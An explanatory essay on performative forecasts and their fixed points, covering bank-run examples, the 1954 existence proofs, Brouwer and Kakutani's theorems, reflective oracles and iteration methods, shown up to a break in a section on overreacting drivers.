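# Self-referential forecasts and their fixed points

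## What changes when a forecast affects the thing it forecasts?

A self-referential forecast influences the event it describes. A newspaper that reports a high chance of a bank run gives depositors a reason to withdraw their money, and a navigation service that reports an empty road sends drivers onto it. Inflation forecasts, credit scores and epidemic projections can also influence what they predict. Unlike astronomers, forecasters in these fields have to publish numbers that are accurate once people have read them.

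Social scientists have argued about this question for roughly a century. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon responded in 1954 with proofs that a correct public forecast can exist. Machine-learning researchers took up the question around 2020 under the name "performative prediction", meaning prediction that causally affects its own target.

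### Forecasting as evaluation

Most forecasting has the form

prediction = F(x),

where x stands for the data and F for the rule that turns data into a prediction. To forecast the return of a comet, an astronomer puts in past observations and reads off a date. The sociologist Robert Merton chose this case for his contrast with human affairs: as Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, pointed out, predicting the return of Halley's comet does nothing to its orbit, whereas a rumour that a bank is insolvent can finish the bank.

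Supervised learning, the standard way of training a predictive model on past examples, relies on the same assumption. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal of supervised learning as finding a model with the smallest expected error on cases from a fixed distribution. Because the distribution is fixed, swapping one model for another changes the predictions but not the data.

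A function F gives exactly one output for each input x, so anyone who has F and x can find the answer by doing the calculation once. The calculation may be long, and F may describe the world badly, but these are ordinary problems.

### The forecast as one of its own inputs

Suppose now that the forecast has an effect. The outcome depends on the data and on the announced number together, and the forecaster wants a p for which

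p = F(x, p).

That line is an equation, so it states a condition that some values of p meet and others do not. A programmer might misread it as an instruction to compute the right-hand side from the current p and store the result as the new p. That always produces a number, but usually the wrong one. For example, if F(x, p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, putting in 0.5 gives 0.45, so 0.5 fails. Putting in 0.45 gives 0.425, so 0.45 fails too. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives p = 0.4, and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.4.

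Publishing a forecast does not change the data x. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of a patient's risk of heart disease. Publishing the risk may change the patient's treatment and habits, and therefore the risk, but it cannot change the patient's smoking history. We can therefore hold x fixed and write f(p) for F(x, p). The function f, called the reaction function, gives the probability that the event happens once the forecaster has announced p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that if the forecaster is unsure about some part of x, averaging over the possibilities still gives a function of p alone. A fixed point of f, or self-consistent forecast, is a number p with f(p) = p, which means the forecast is still correct after people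 have heard it.

The value f(p) is the chance of the event if the forecaster were to announce p, which can differ from how often the event happened after past announcements of p. For example, newspapers may print alarming figures mostly about weak banks, which fail more often whatever the newspapers print. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, therefore define the reaction causally, as the distribution of outcomes that results from an intervention setting the forecast.

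Much confusion comes from failing to separate two tasks, working out f(p) for a hypothetical announcement and choosing what to announce. The first is still ordinary evaluation and involves no circularity. An example is working out what depositors would do if tomorrow's paper printed a forecast of 30 percent. This may be hard, since perhaps no paper has ever printed that number, and in Perdomo's set-up the forecaster does not know the reaction beforehand and learns about it only by publishing predictions and watching what follows. Choosing what to announce is circular because it requires solving f(p) = p. A forecaster who knew f perfectly could answer every hypothetical question but would still have to solve that equation.

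### A bank run, worked through

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, with readers using the prediction to decide whether to take their money out. The feedback works through other depositors. In the sequence that Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, lays out, one depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws, the withdrawal makes a second depositor more likely to believe it, and so on until the bank really does fail. Oesterheld and colleagues compress all of this into a single curve, an illustration with no data behind it:

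f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

where p is the announced chance of a run.

Suppose depositors currently expect a run with probability 0.5. The three brackets are then 0.4, −0.1 and −0.4. Their product is 0.016, one and a half times that is 0.024, and so f(0.5) = 0.476. A forecast of 0.476 is right if the forecaster keeps it secret. Grunberg and Modigliani called such a forecast private, meaning that it has no causal power. If the newspaper prints it, depositors who believe it expect 0.476 instead of 0.5, and slightly fewer of them withdraw. The true chance of a run falls to f(0.476), about 0.446, so the printed forecast is now too high. Printing a correction to 0.446 lowers the true chance again, to about 0.410.

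This regress, in which each adjusted forecast is falsified in turn, had led earlier writers to think that correct public prediction might be impossible. In a 1963 article, the philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 theorem, which answered them, to mean that correct prediction is possible if successive published forecasts converge on a correct one. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake. A forecaster who knows f doesn't need to publish a series of false forecasts before a true one. The forecaster can calculate the correct forecast privately, for example by repeated substitution (discussed in a later section), and publish only the result.

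In this example the paperwork is short. Setting f(p) = p and cancelling p from both sides leaves

1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) = 0,

and a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero. So the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and there are no others. The table gives the true chance of a run after various announcements.

| Announced chance p | True chance f(p) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | +0.081 |
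| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | −0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | −0.024 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 | +0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

A newspaper would be right whether it printed 10 percent or 90 percent about the same bank on the same morning. No announcement on this curve misses the true figure by more than about 8 percentage points, but the true figure ranges from about 8 percent to about 95 percent depending on what the paper prints. An editor who checked only for accuracy could easily overlook the forecast's much larger effect on the outcome.

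### What goes missing

The equation f(p) = p may have no solution. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. A forecast of 90 percent triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20 percent, while a forecast of 20 percent leaves the patient without the care and at 90 percent risk. No other forecast can be correct either, because the true risk is always one of those two numbers. There is no fixed point because the reaction function jumps at the threshold; the 1954 proofs guarantee at least one for reaction functions without jumps.

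The hospital can avoid the loop by giving a conditional forecast. "90 percent without extra care, 20 percent with it" remains correct whatever anyone does after reading it. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast influences the outcome only through the condition. Each half of the forecast can then be evaluated directly. But a patient's family asking for the chance of survival wants a single number, and the loop still applies to that number.

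There may also be more than one correct forecast. The bank has three fixed points with the same balance sheet, so complete knowledge of x does not determine the answer. Economists have found the same thing in models without a forecaster. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig showed that ordinary deposit contracts have several equilibria, one of which is a bank run.

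*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) treats having several self-consistent answers as the usual case. That seems too strong as a general rule, because much depends on how strong the feedback is. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026) shows this with a model of a restaurant where each customer has a personal willingness to pay and also likes a full room. The share of people who go must equal the share who would want to go given that attendance, which is a fixed-point equation of the same form as the bank's. When the taste for company is weak, every price has exactly one attendance level that satisfies the equation. When the taste is strong enough, a range of prices allows both a crowded restaurant and a nearly empty one, and which of them occurs depends on history.

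Finally, evaluating f once is no longer enough to find a correct forecast. Evaluating it at what depositors currently believe gave 0.476, which is not a fixed point or especially near one. Checking a candidate still takes only one evaluation, since 0.6 is correct if f(0.6) = 0.6. Finding a candidate worth checking requires a search, though the bank's cubic is unusually easy because its solutions can be read directly from its formula.

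These complications disappear when the forecast has no effect on the event. The reaction function is then constant, with f(p) equal to some q for every p, so the only solution of f(p) = p is q. Solving and evaluating therefore give the same result, as in comet forecasting. The distinction depends on whether any causal path leads from the announcement to the event, which does not quite match Merton's division between nature and human affairs. Perdomo, for example, counts climate forecasts as performative because they shape policies that in turn affect the weather.

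### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a forecast that comes true at least partly because someone made it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a lender who judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A self-defeating forecast is one whose announcement moves the outcome away from it. The 90 percent risk of death in Hudson's hospital would have been accurate if kept private, but announcing it makes it false. Similarly, if a public forecast pointed to a safe profit in a financial market, traders would buy until the price had risen and the profit had gone. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) uses this argument to explain why easily exploited patterns in prices do not last.

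Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts are both causal ideas, but formulas tend to leave out the causation. Oesterheld and colleagues use "self-fulfilling" for any fixed point, which on a literal reading includes a correct prediction about a comet. Boeken and colleagues formalise a self-defeating forecast as any F that differs from the distribution it induces, which includes a forecast that is wrong because an astronomer made an arithmetic error. The equation f(p) = p tests whether a forecast is correct after its announcement. Whether the announcement made it correct depends on whether a different p would have led to a different f(p). Biggs builds this counterfactual into his definition, under which a calming forecast, such as the bank's 0.1, can be as self-fulfilling as an alarming one, such as its 0.9.

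### Calibration and scoring rules

Calibration is a standard test of forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In the performative case, the frequencies that count are those that follow publication. Suppose a thousand banks all react according to the curve above. A forecaster who announces a 0.1 probability of a run at each bank will see about 100 runs, and one who announces 0.9 will see about 900, so both are perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who announces 0.3 for each bank is not calibrated, because about 246 runs will follow instead of 300.

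A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the announced probability and what then happened. It is proper if an honest probability earns the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. The best-known example, the Brier score, charges a penalty of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty works out as

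(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

With q at 0.3, an honest report has an average penalty of 0.21, and a report of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.25. The forecaster can't change the second term, so they do best to report p = q, which makes the first term zero. This reasoning requires q to stay fixed as p varies. Boeken and colleagues found this requirement stated as early as 1956, in a paper where John McCarthy assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. For the bank, q is f(p), so the choice of p changes both terms.

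## Is there always a forecast that stays true once announced?

Morgenstern's answer in 1928 was no. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that economists of the 1920s were eager to apply new statistical methods to the course of the economy. Morgenstern thought statistics and economic theory could never be enough to forecast it, because people would react to every published forecast, including one already adjusted for their reaction.

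This regress shows that adjusting a forecast one step at a time may never finish. Some number might still need no adjustment, and the replies of 1954 built on that possibility.

### The replies of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied the market for a single commodity in *The Predictability of Social Events*. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) condenses their model into p = R(P), where P is the published price forecast and p is the resulting price. The forecast affects p because suppliers' decisions depend on the price they expect, which in turn depends on P.

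Suppose the price in dollars is 12 − 0.5E, where E is the price suppliers expect. A higher expected price leads them to produce more, which pushes the actual price down. Without a forecast, they expect 10, so the price will be 7. If a forecaster publishes 7 and everyone believes it, suppliers cut production and the price rises to 8.50. A correct public forecast P has to satisfy P = 12 − 0.5P, which gives P = 8.

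That answer assumes that suppliers fully trust the forecast. If they only half believe it, and expect a price midway between their original 10 and the published P, the correct forecast is 7.60. The correct forecast therefore changes with the level of trust, and publishing 8 to half-believing suppliers will lead to a price of 7.50.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction, where the forecast is not announced and does not affect the outcome. This seems to understate the difficulty of public prediction, since a public forecaster must also know how far the public trusts forecasts. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster must know every equation in the model as well as the level of trust, so a correct forecast could exist without anyone ever learning what it is.

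Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes this requirement by letting people revise their expectations after forecast errors. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. When there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible wherever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. When nearly everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast fully, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not.

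In a 1954 paper, Simon asked the same question about elections. A published poll can produce a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the leading candidate, or an underdog effect, in which they move towards the trailing one. Simon wanted to know whether a pollster who understood these effects could still publish a result that came true.

Here is a version with invented numbers. A candidate would win 55 percent of the vote if the published forecast were a tie. With a bandwagon effect, each additional 10 points in the forecast add 2 points to the candidate's vote, so

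f(p) = 0.55 + 0.2(p − 0.5),

where p is now a share of the vote instead of a probability. If the pollster publishes 55 percent, the candidate gets 56. Solving f(p) = p gives 56.25 percent, which is the only forecast that comes true. With an underdog effect of the same size the sign of the last term changes. Publishing 55 percent then produces 54, and the correct forecast is about 54.2.

Real voters' reactions won't be linear, and an electorate may contain people of both kinds. The 1954 proofs are useful because they hold for a reaction of any shape, as long as it has no jumps.

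### The proof for one number

Let f be a reaction function that takes any announced p between 0 and 1 and gives a result between 0 and 1. Suppose f is continuous, which means roughly that its graph has no breaks. Define

g(p) = f(p) − p,

the amount by which the result exceeds the forecast. At the two ends of the range,

g(0) = f(0) − 0 ≥ 0, because f(0) cannot be below 0, and

g(1) = f(1) − 1 ≤ 0, because f(1) cannot be above 1.

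If g is zero at 0 or 1, that point is a fixed point. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since f is continuous, so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem g equals zero at some point p* between 0 and 1. Then f(p*) = p*.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a square. The forecast runs along the bottom, the outcome runs up the side, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The left edge lies on or above the diagonal, and the right edge lies on or below it. Any curve drawn from the left edge to the right must therefore touch the diagonal, provided it stays inside the square and is drawn without lifting the pencil.

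The proof holds regardless of why people react to the forecast as they do. It shows that at least one correct forecast exists, but not how many. For example, the bank-run curve from the previous section is continuous and crosses the diagonal three times, so three different forecasts would each be correct if announced.

### Several numbers at once

A central bank may publish forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth together, and each outcome may depend on all three forecasts. The forecast is then a list of numbers, p = (p₁, …, pₙ), and f returns a list of the same length. Applying the one-number proof to each item separately doesn't work, because the inflation forecast that comes true may depend on the unemployment forecast.

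Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on the fixed-point theorem that the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had proved early in the twentieth century. It states that a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. A set is closed if it includes its boundary, and convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Lists of n numbers between 0 and 1 form an n-dimensional cube, which is closed, bounded and convex.

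A common proof works by contradiction and is easiest to picture on a disc. Suppose f moved every point of the disc. Then for each point p we could draw an arrow from f(p) through p and on to the rim. Sending each p to the point where its arrow meets the rim would move the whole disc continuously onto the rim, while leaving every point of the rim in place. But no continuous function can do this, just as a drum skin can't be pulled entirely onto its hoop without tearing. So f must leave at least one point where it is.

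The argument does not show where that point lies. As Perdomo notes, the 1954 papers established that correct public forecasts exist but did not address how a forecaster might find one efficiently.

### Which assumptions matter

Probabilities and vote shares are always bounded, but prices need not be. If the price always ends up a dollar above the announced forecast P, then f(P) = P + 1 and no forecast is correct. Grunberg and Modigliani therefore had to assume that prices were bounded.

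The set of permitted forecasts also has to include its boundary. Suppose an agency forbids its forecasters to announce certainty, and the reaction is f(p) = (1 + p)/2. Announcing 0.9 then produces a probability of 0.95, and announcing 0.99 produces 0.995. The only fixed point is 1, which the agency doesn't allow.

Convexity can fail in less obvious ways. If a museum publishes the time of day at which it expects to be busiest, and visitors respond so that the peak always comes an hour later than announced, no announced time is ever right. Shifting every time by an hour is continuous, but times of day form a circle, which is not convex.

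The most disputed assumption is continuity. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a simple example of what happens without it. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 if the forecast is below 1/2, so no forecast can match the outcome it produces. Someone who keeps replacing the forecast with the latest outcome will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If the penalty is squared error, the best single forecast is 1/2, even though the outcome is then 0.

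The intensive-care unit in the previous section has the same structure, as does a person who reads a prediction of their own behaviour and does the opposite out of spite.

A jump doesn't always cause such a large error. In an example from Perdomo, announcing a forecast p makes the chance of the event p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5. There is again no fixed point, but every forecast is within one percentage point of the truth. In general, when f drops across the diagonal, the forecaster can find a number near the drop that misses by about half the drop's height or less, so a small drop still allows a nearly accurate forecast.

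### Votes and continuity

In the early 1980s, the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon could not legitimately use continuous variables, since votes come in whole numbers. Aubert also argued that mathematics alone cannot establish facts about society, even about what is possible, and that Simon's proof was redundant because published election forecasts had already come true.

The objection about continuity reappeared in 1998, when the cosmologist John Barrow wrote to *The Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Barrow was answering the economist Steven Durlauf, who had said in a review of Barrow's book *Impossibility* that this criticism missed the point about self-consistent prediction. Simon was still writing on the subject in 1997, when he published *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*.

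Aubert and Barrow are right that there may be no forecast that exactly matches the result once announced. In an election with 10,000 voters, a candidate's share moves in steps of 0.01 percentage points, and the correct forecast may fall between two steps. But suppose the true share always stays within half a vote of some continuous curve. The curve has a fixed point, and announcing it gives an error of at most 0.005 percentage points, which is too small to show up in the figures pollsters publish.

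Often the forecaster can avoid even this error by forecasting an expected share or a probability. A voter either votes or stays home, but their chance of voting can rise gradually, say from 60 to 61 percent, as the forecast changes. If everyone's chances change gradually, the expected result is a continuous function of the forecast.

If a higher forecast never reduces the candidate's vote, as in a pure bandwagon effect, f has a fixed point even if it isn't continuous. It may jump upwards as p rises, but it starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and a function that never falls cannot pass from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it. Only a downward jump can remove the fixed point, so the difficult case is an underdog effect in which many voters change their minds at the same published number.

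Aubert's other complaints prove less than they seem to. Morgenstern had argued that feedback by itself makes correct public forecasts impossible, and Simon refuted this by proving that they exist under stated conditions. He didn't need to show that any real electorate has a continuous reaction function, which no theorem can do. Pointing to past successes is a weaker reply to Morgenstern, because those forecasts may have come true by luck or had no effect on the voters.

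A better criticism is that social reactions often jump sharply for reasons unrelated to counting votes. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some writers, including Henshel in 1995, thought continuous reaction functions so unlike real social life that the theorem would rarely apply. That claim is hard to justify for large groups of people who respond at different points, because their separate jumps add up to a nearly smooth overall reaction. It is easier to justify for institutions with a single cut-off. Perdomo, for example, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold.

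### Rational expectations

In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed the hypothesis of rational expectations, which holds that firms' expectations tend to agree with the predictions of the relevant economic theory, given the same information. Finding such expectations has the same mathematical form as the forecaster's problem. In the commodity market above, the price is 12 − 0.5E when suppliers expect E. Suppliers with rational expectations expect the price that their own expectations will bring about, so E = 12 − 0.5E and E = 8. A public forecast must also be 8 to come true if suppliers trust it completely.

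Suppliers now reach the fixed point on their own, so publishing a forecast of 8 tells them nothing new and leaves the price unchanged. Muth, citing Grunberg and Modigliani, concluded that a public prediction would have no substantial effect on the economy unless it contained inside information. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, Muth built on the 1954 proofs, although both Modigliani and Simon were known to view rational expectations negatively.

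Morgenstern had attacked an earlier form of the idea, perfect foresight, in 1935. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) treats perfect foresight as the special case of rational expectations in a world without uncertainty. In the paper's translation from the German, Morgenstern argues that perfect foresight would require "at least demigods" rather than ordinary people, because every participant would have to master economic theory. His criticism concerns whether real people could find the fixed point and act on it. This doesn't affect the existence proofs, which use the mathematics of continuous functions and can't settle what people are able to do.

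In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) returned to Grunberg and Modigliani's question using a model of general equilibrium, where many people trade many goods under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast is based on a very narrow class of data.

The choice of data can prevent any forecast from staying true once announced, as an example known to economists since the 1970s shows. Suppose only some traders have heard the news about an asset, and a forecaster infers the news from the asset's price. If the price after good news differs at all from the price after bad news, the published forecast reveals the news to everyone. In some markets, trading by fully informed people would then bring the price to the same level in both cases. But then the forecaster can't infer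 anything from the price, the other traders stay uninformed, and their trading makes the two prices differ again. Neither situation can last. This can happen even if every trader's preferences are smooth, because the information revealed by the price jumps from nothing to everything as soon as the two prices differ slightly.

### Randomising at a jump

A forecaster facing a jump can sometimes be correct on average by randomising. In the example where the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, the forecaster can toss a fair coin each day and publish 0.49 after heads and 0.51 after tails. The event then happens on the days with a forecast of 0.49, which are half of all days in the long run, so its frequency matches the average forecast of 0.5.

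Each individual forecast is still badly wrong. The event always happens after an announcement of 0.49 and never after one of 0.51. Perdomo, who uses the same device for the reaction that drops by two percentage points at 0.5, states exactly which checks such a forecaster can pass. A check gives each announced number p a weight c(p), multiplies the weight by the forecasting error, and averages the result. For the two forecasts here, the average is

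½ × 0.51 × c(0.49) − ½ × 0.51 × c(0.51) = 0.255 × [c(0.49) − c(0.51)].

If c is continuous, the forecaster can make this as small as desired by moving the two numbers closer to 1/2. A reader who sorts the days by the published number is using a discontinuous weight and will notice the problem immediately. Perdomo's proposal is therefore accurate for readers who treat 0.49 and 0.51 as nearly the same forecast, even though the people whose behaviour creates the jump treat them as opposites. A later section covers Perdomo's efficient method for finding randomised forecasts.

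This repair relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's to functions F that assign to each p a set of possible results instead of a single result. Suppose that p ranges over a closed, bounded, convex set, that every F(p) is a non-empty convex subset of that set, and that the graph of F includes its boundary. Then some p belongs to F(p).

The theorem applies to the threshold example once we fill in the jump. Let F(p) contain only 1 when p is below 1/2, only 0 when p is above 1/2, and the whole interval from 0 to 1 when p is exactly 1/2. The graph now has a vertical line where it had a gap, and the diagonal crosses that line at 1/2.

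The practical meaning of this fixed point depends on whether the people or the forecaster randomise. If people treat a forecast of exactly 1/2 as a tie and settle it by tossing a coin, the event happens half the time and the forecast is correct in the ordinary sense. If they follow a fixed rule at 1/2, the forecaster has to randomise between nearby numbers, and only the average is correct.

### Machines that ask about themselves

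*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomness at ties to solve a similar problem about computer programs. It begins with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code and predict each other perfectly. If the first program chooses heads, the second will predict this and choose tails, so the first should have chosen tails, and so on. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

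Their solution gives all the programs access to an oracle, which in computer science means an imaginary device that answers a specified type of question. A program M may toss coins and consult the oracle, and then it outputs 0 or 1. The question (M, p) asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules, even when M consults the same oracle:

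- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the answer were always yes, and would always output 1 if it were always no.

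Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − q, and there are three cases to check.

1. If 1 − q is greater than 0.5, the oracle must always answer yes. Then q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction.
2. If 1 − q is less than 0.5, the oracle must always answer no. Then q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, a contradiction.
3. If 1 − q is exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer at random. Then q = 0.5, which is consistent.

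The oracle therefore answers yes half the time, and the program outputs 1 half the time. If the program instead queries the oracle about a probability of 0.3, the same reasoning gives 1 − q = 0.3, so the oracle answers yes 70 percent of the time.

The program still contradicts every answer it receives, but this doesn't make the answers wrong. The question was about a probability, not about what the program would do on that occasion, and the probability is exactly at the dividing line, where the rules allow either answer. No such rule applies to a newspaper whose readers act on the printed number, so its randomised forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 were each wrong.

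To prove that a single reflective oracle exists for all such programs, Fallenstein and colleagues assign each possible question a number for the chance that the oracle answers yes, and each program a number for the chance that it outputs 1. They then write down how these numbers constrain each other. A program that tosses a fair coin, for example, must have a value halfway between those of its two possible continuations. When a program's value equals the p in a question, the chance of a yes may be anything from 0 to 1, which fills in the jump as in the threshold example. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some set of numbers satisfies all the constraints at once.

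The construction also works for Matching Pennies. Each program queries the oracle about which of its two actions has the higher expected payoff, and acts on the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, both programs therefore choose heads half the time. In games with several equilibria, each equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the existence of a consistent answer again does not determine which equilibrium occurs.

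For finite collections of questions that meet certain conditions, any method of finding Nash equilibria will also find the oracle's answers. The general proof doesn't provide a way to find them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds on reflective oracles to construct strategies that are computable in the limit, meaning that a computer can produce approximations that converge to the right answer but may never be able to determine how close they are. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are playing.

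## How can a forecaster find a self-consistent answer?

Suppose a forecaster can work out f(p) privately for any hypothetical announcement p, perhaps by simulating the bank's depositors. Each evaluation may take a long time, so a good method finds a fixed point in few evaluations.

Each evaluation also gives the gap, f(p) − p, so a forecaster who can't reach a fixed point exactly can stop once the gap is too small to matter.

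### Repeated substitution

The simplest method is iteration. The forecaster picks a starting value p₀, computes p₁ = f(p₀), then p₂ = f(p₁), and so on. If the sequence converges and f is continuous, the limit is a fixed point, because pₙ and f(pₙ) both approach it. The table shows iterations of the bank-run curve from the first section, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), from four starting values.

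| Step | Start 0.50 | Start 0.59 | Start 0.61 | Start 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.588 | 0.612 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.572 | 0.627 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.519 | 0.670 | 0.880 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.858 | 0.900 |
| 40 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Starting values of 0.59 and 0.61 lead to forecasts 80 percentage points apart, because every start below 0.6 ends at 0.1 and every start above it ends at 0.9. Between 0.1 and 0.6, for example, f(p) is smaller than p but larger than 0.1, so the sequence keeps falling but stays above 0.1. It must converge to a fixed point, and 0.1 is the only one below 0.6.

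Iteration finds the third fixed point, 0.6, only by starting there.

### The slope rule

The slope of f explains the difference. Let p* be a fixed point and let e be a small error, so that the current value is p* + e. Close to p* the curve is nearly a straight line with some slope s, which gives

f(p* + e) ≈ f(p*) + s·e = p* + s·e.

One step of iteration therefore multiplies the error by about s, and n steps multiply it by about sⁿ. The error shrinks toward zero if s is between −1 and 1, and it grows if s is above 1 or below −1. If the slope s is negative, the sequence alternates between the two sides of p*. If s is exactly 1 or −1, the straight-line approximation doesn't show whether the error shrinks or grows.

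Differentiating the bank's cubic gives these slopes at its fixed points:

- At 0.1, s = 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4.
- At 0.6, s = 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.225.
- At 0.9, s = 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64.

Five steps add about two decimal places of accuracy near 0.1, since 0.4⁵ is about 0.01, and about one near 0.9. Near 0.6, each step makes the error 22.5 percent larger, so even a rounding error in the starting value will eventually move the sequence away from 0.6.

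When a forecast consists of several numbers, a matrix of partial derivatives replaces the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues state that iteration converges from nearby starting points if every eigenvalue of that matrix at the fixed point has absolute value below 1.

In the previous section's commodity market, a forecast of P leads to a price of 12 − 0.5P, so the slope is −0.5. If the forecaster starts at 10 and uses each resulting price as the next forecast, the prices are 7, 8.50, 7.75 and 8.125, which approach 8 from alternate sides. Economists call this pattern a cobweb, after its shape on a supply-and-demand graph. Palacio-Vera describes how Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work in 1964 by adding public forecasts to a cobweb market. The price oscillated less and less until it reached equilibrium if the forecast was exactly right and the market was locally stable, but it never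 reached equilibrium if the forecast was wrong.

### A guarantee before starting

The slope rule has a practical weakness: it uses the slope at the fixed point, which the forecaster hasn't found yet. Banach's fixed-point theorem replaces it with a condition on the whole function. Suppose there is a constant L below 1 such that

|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L·|p − q|

for every p and q, so that f is a contraction. Then f has exactly one fixed point p*, and iteration reaches it from any start. *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023) gives the error bound as

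|pₙ − p*| ≤ Lⁿ·|p₀ − p*|.

Applying the contraction condition repeatedly to pₙ and p* gives the bound. The condition also shows that the fixed point is unique. If p and q were both fixed points, then |p − q| = |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L·|p − q|, which is impossible with L below 1 unless p and q are equal.

The bound contains the unknown p*, but a forecaster can turn it into one that uses only the gap. The distance from p to p* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p*, and the second of these is at most L·|p − p*|. Rearranging gives

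|p − p*| ≤ |f(p) − p| / (1 − L).

Simon's pollster can use this directly. In the bandwagon example, f(p) = 0.55 + 0.2(p − 0.5), so L is 0.2. A forecast of 0.55 leads to a result of 0.56, a gap of 0.01, so the correct forecast is at most 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125 away. Iteration gives 0.56, 0.562, 0.5624 and 0.56248, and the correct forecast is 0.5625. No real poll is precise enough to justify even these four evaluations.

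The bank's curve isn't a contraction, because it has three fixed points and a contraction can have at most one. Its slope rises to about 1.245 in the middle. But between 0 and 0.25 the slope stays below 0.89 and f maps that interval into itself, so a forecaster who has other reasons to expect a low answer can apply the theorem there. Starting from 0.25, the theorem bounds the error after ten steps at about 0.05, though the actual error is under 0.0001.

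The guarantee no longer holds when L equals 1. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever and never reaches the fixed point at 0.5.

### When people overreact

Stronger self-defeating reactions cause worse trouble. Let p be the announced chance that a road will be congested, and suppose drivers avoid the road more as the forecast rises:

f(p) = 1/(1 + exp(8(p − 0.5))).

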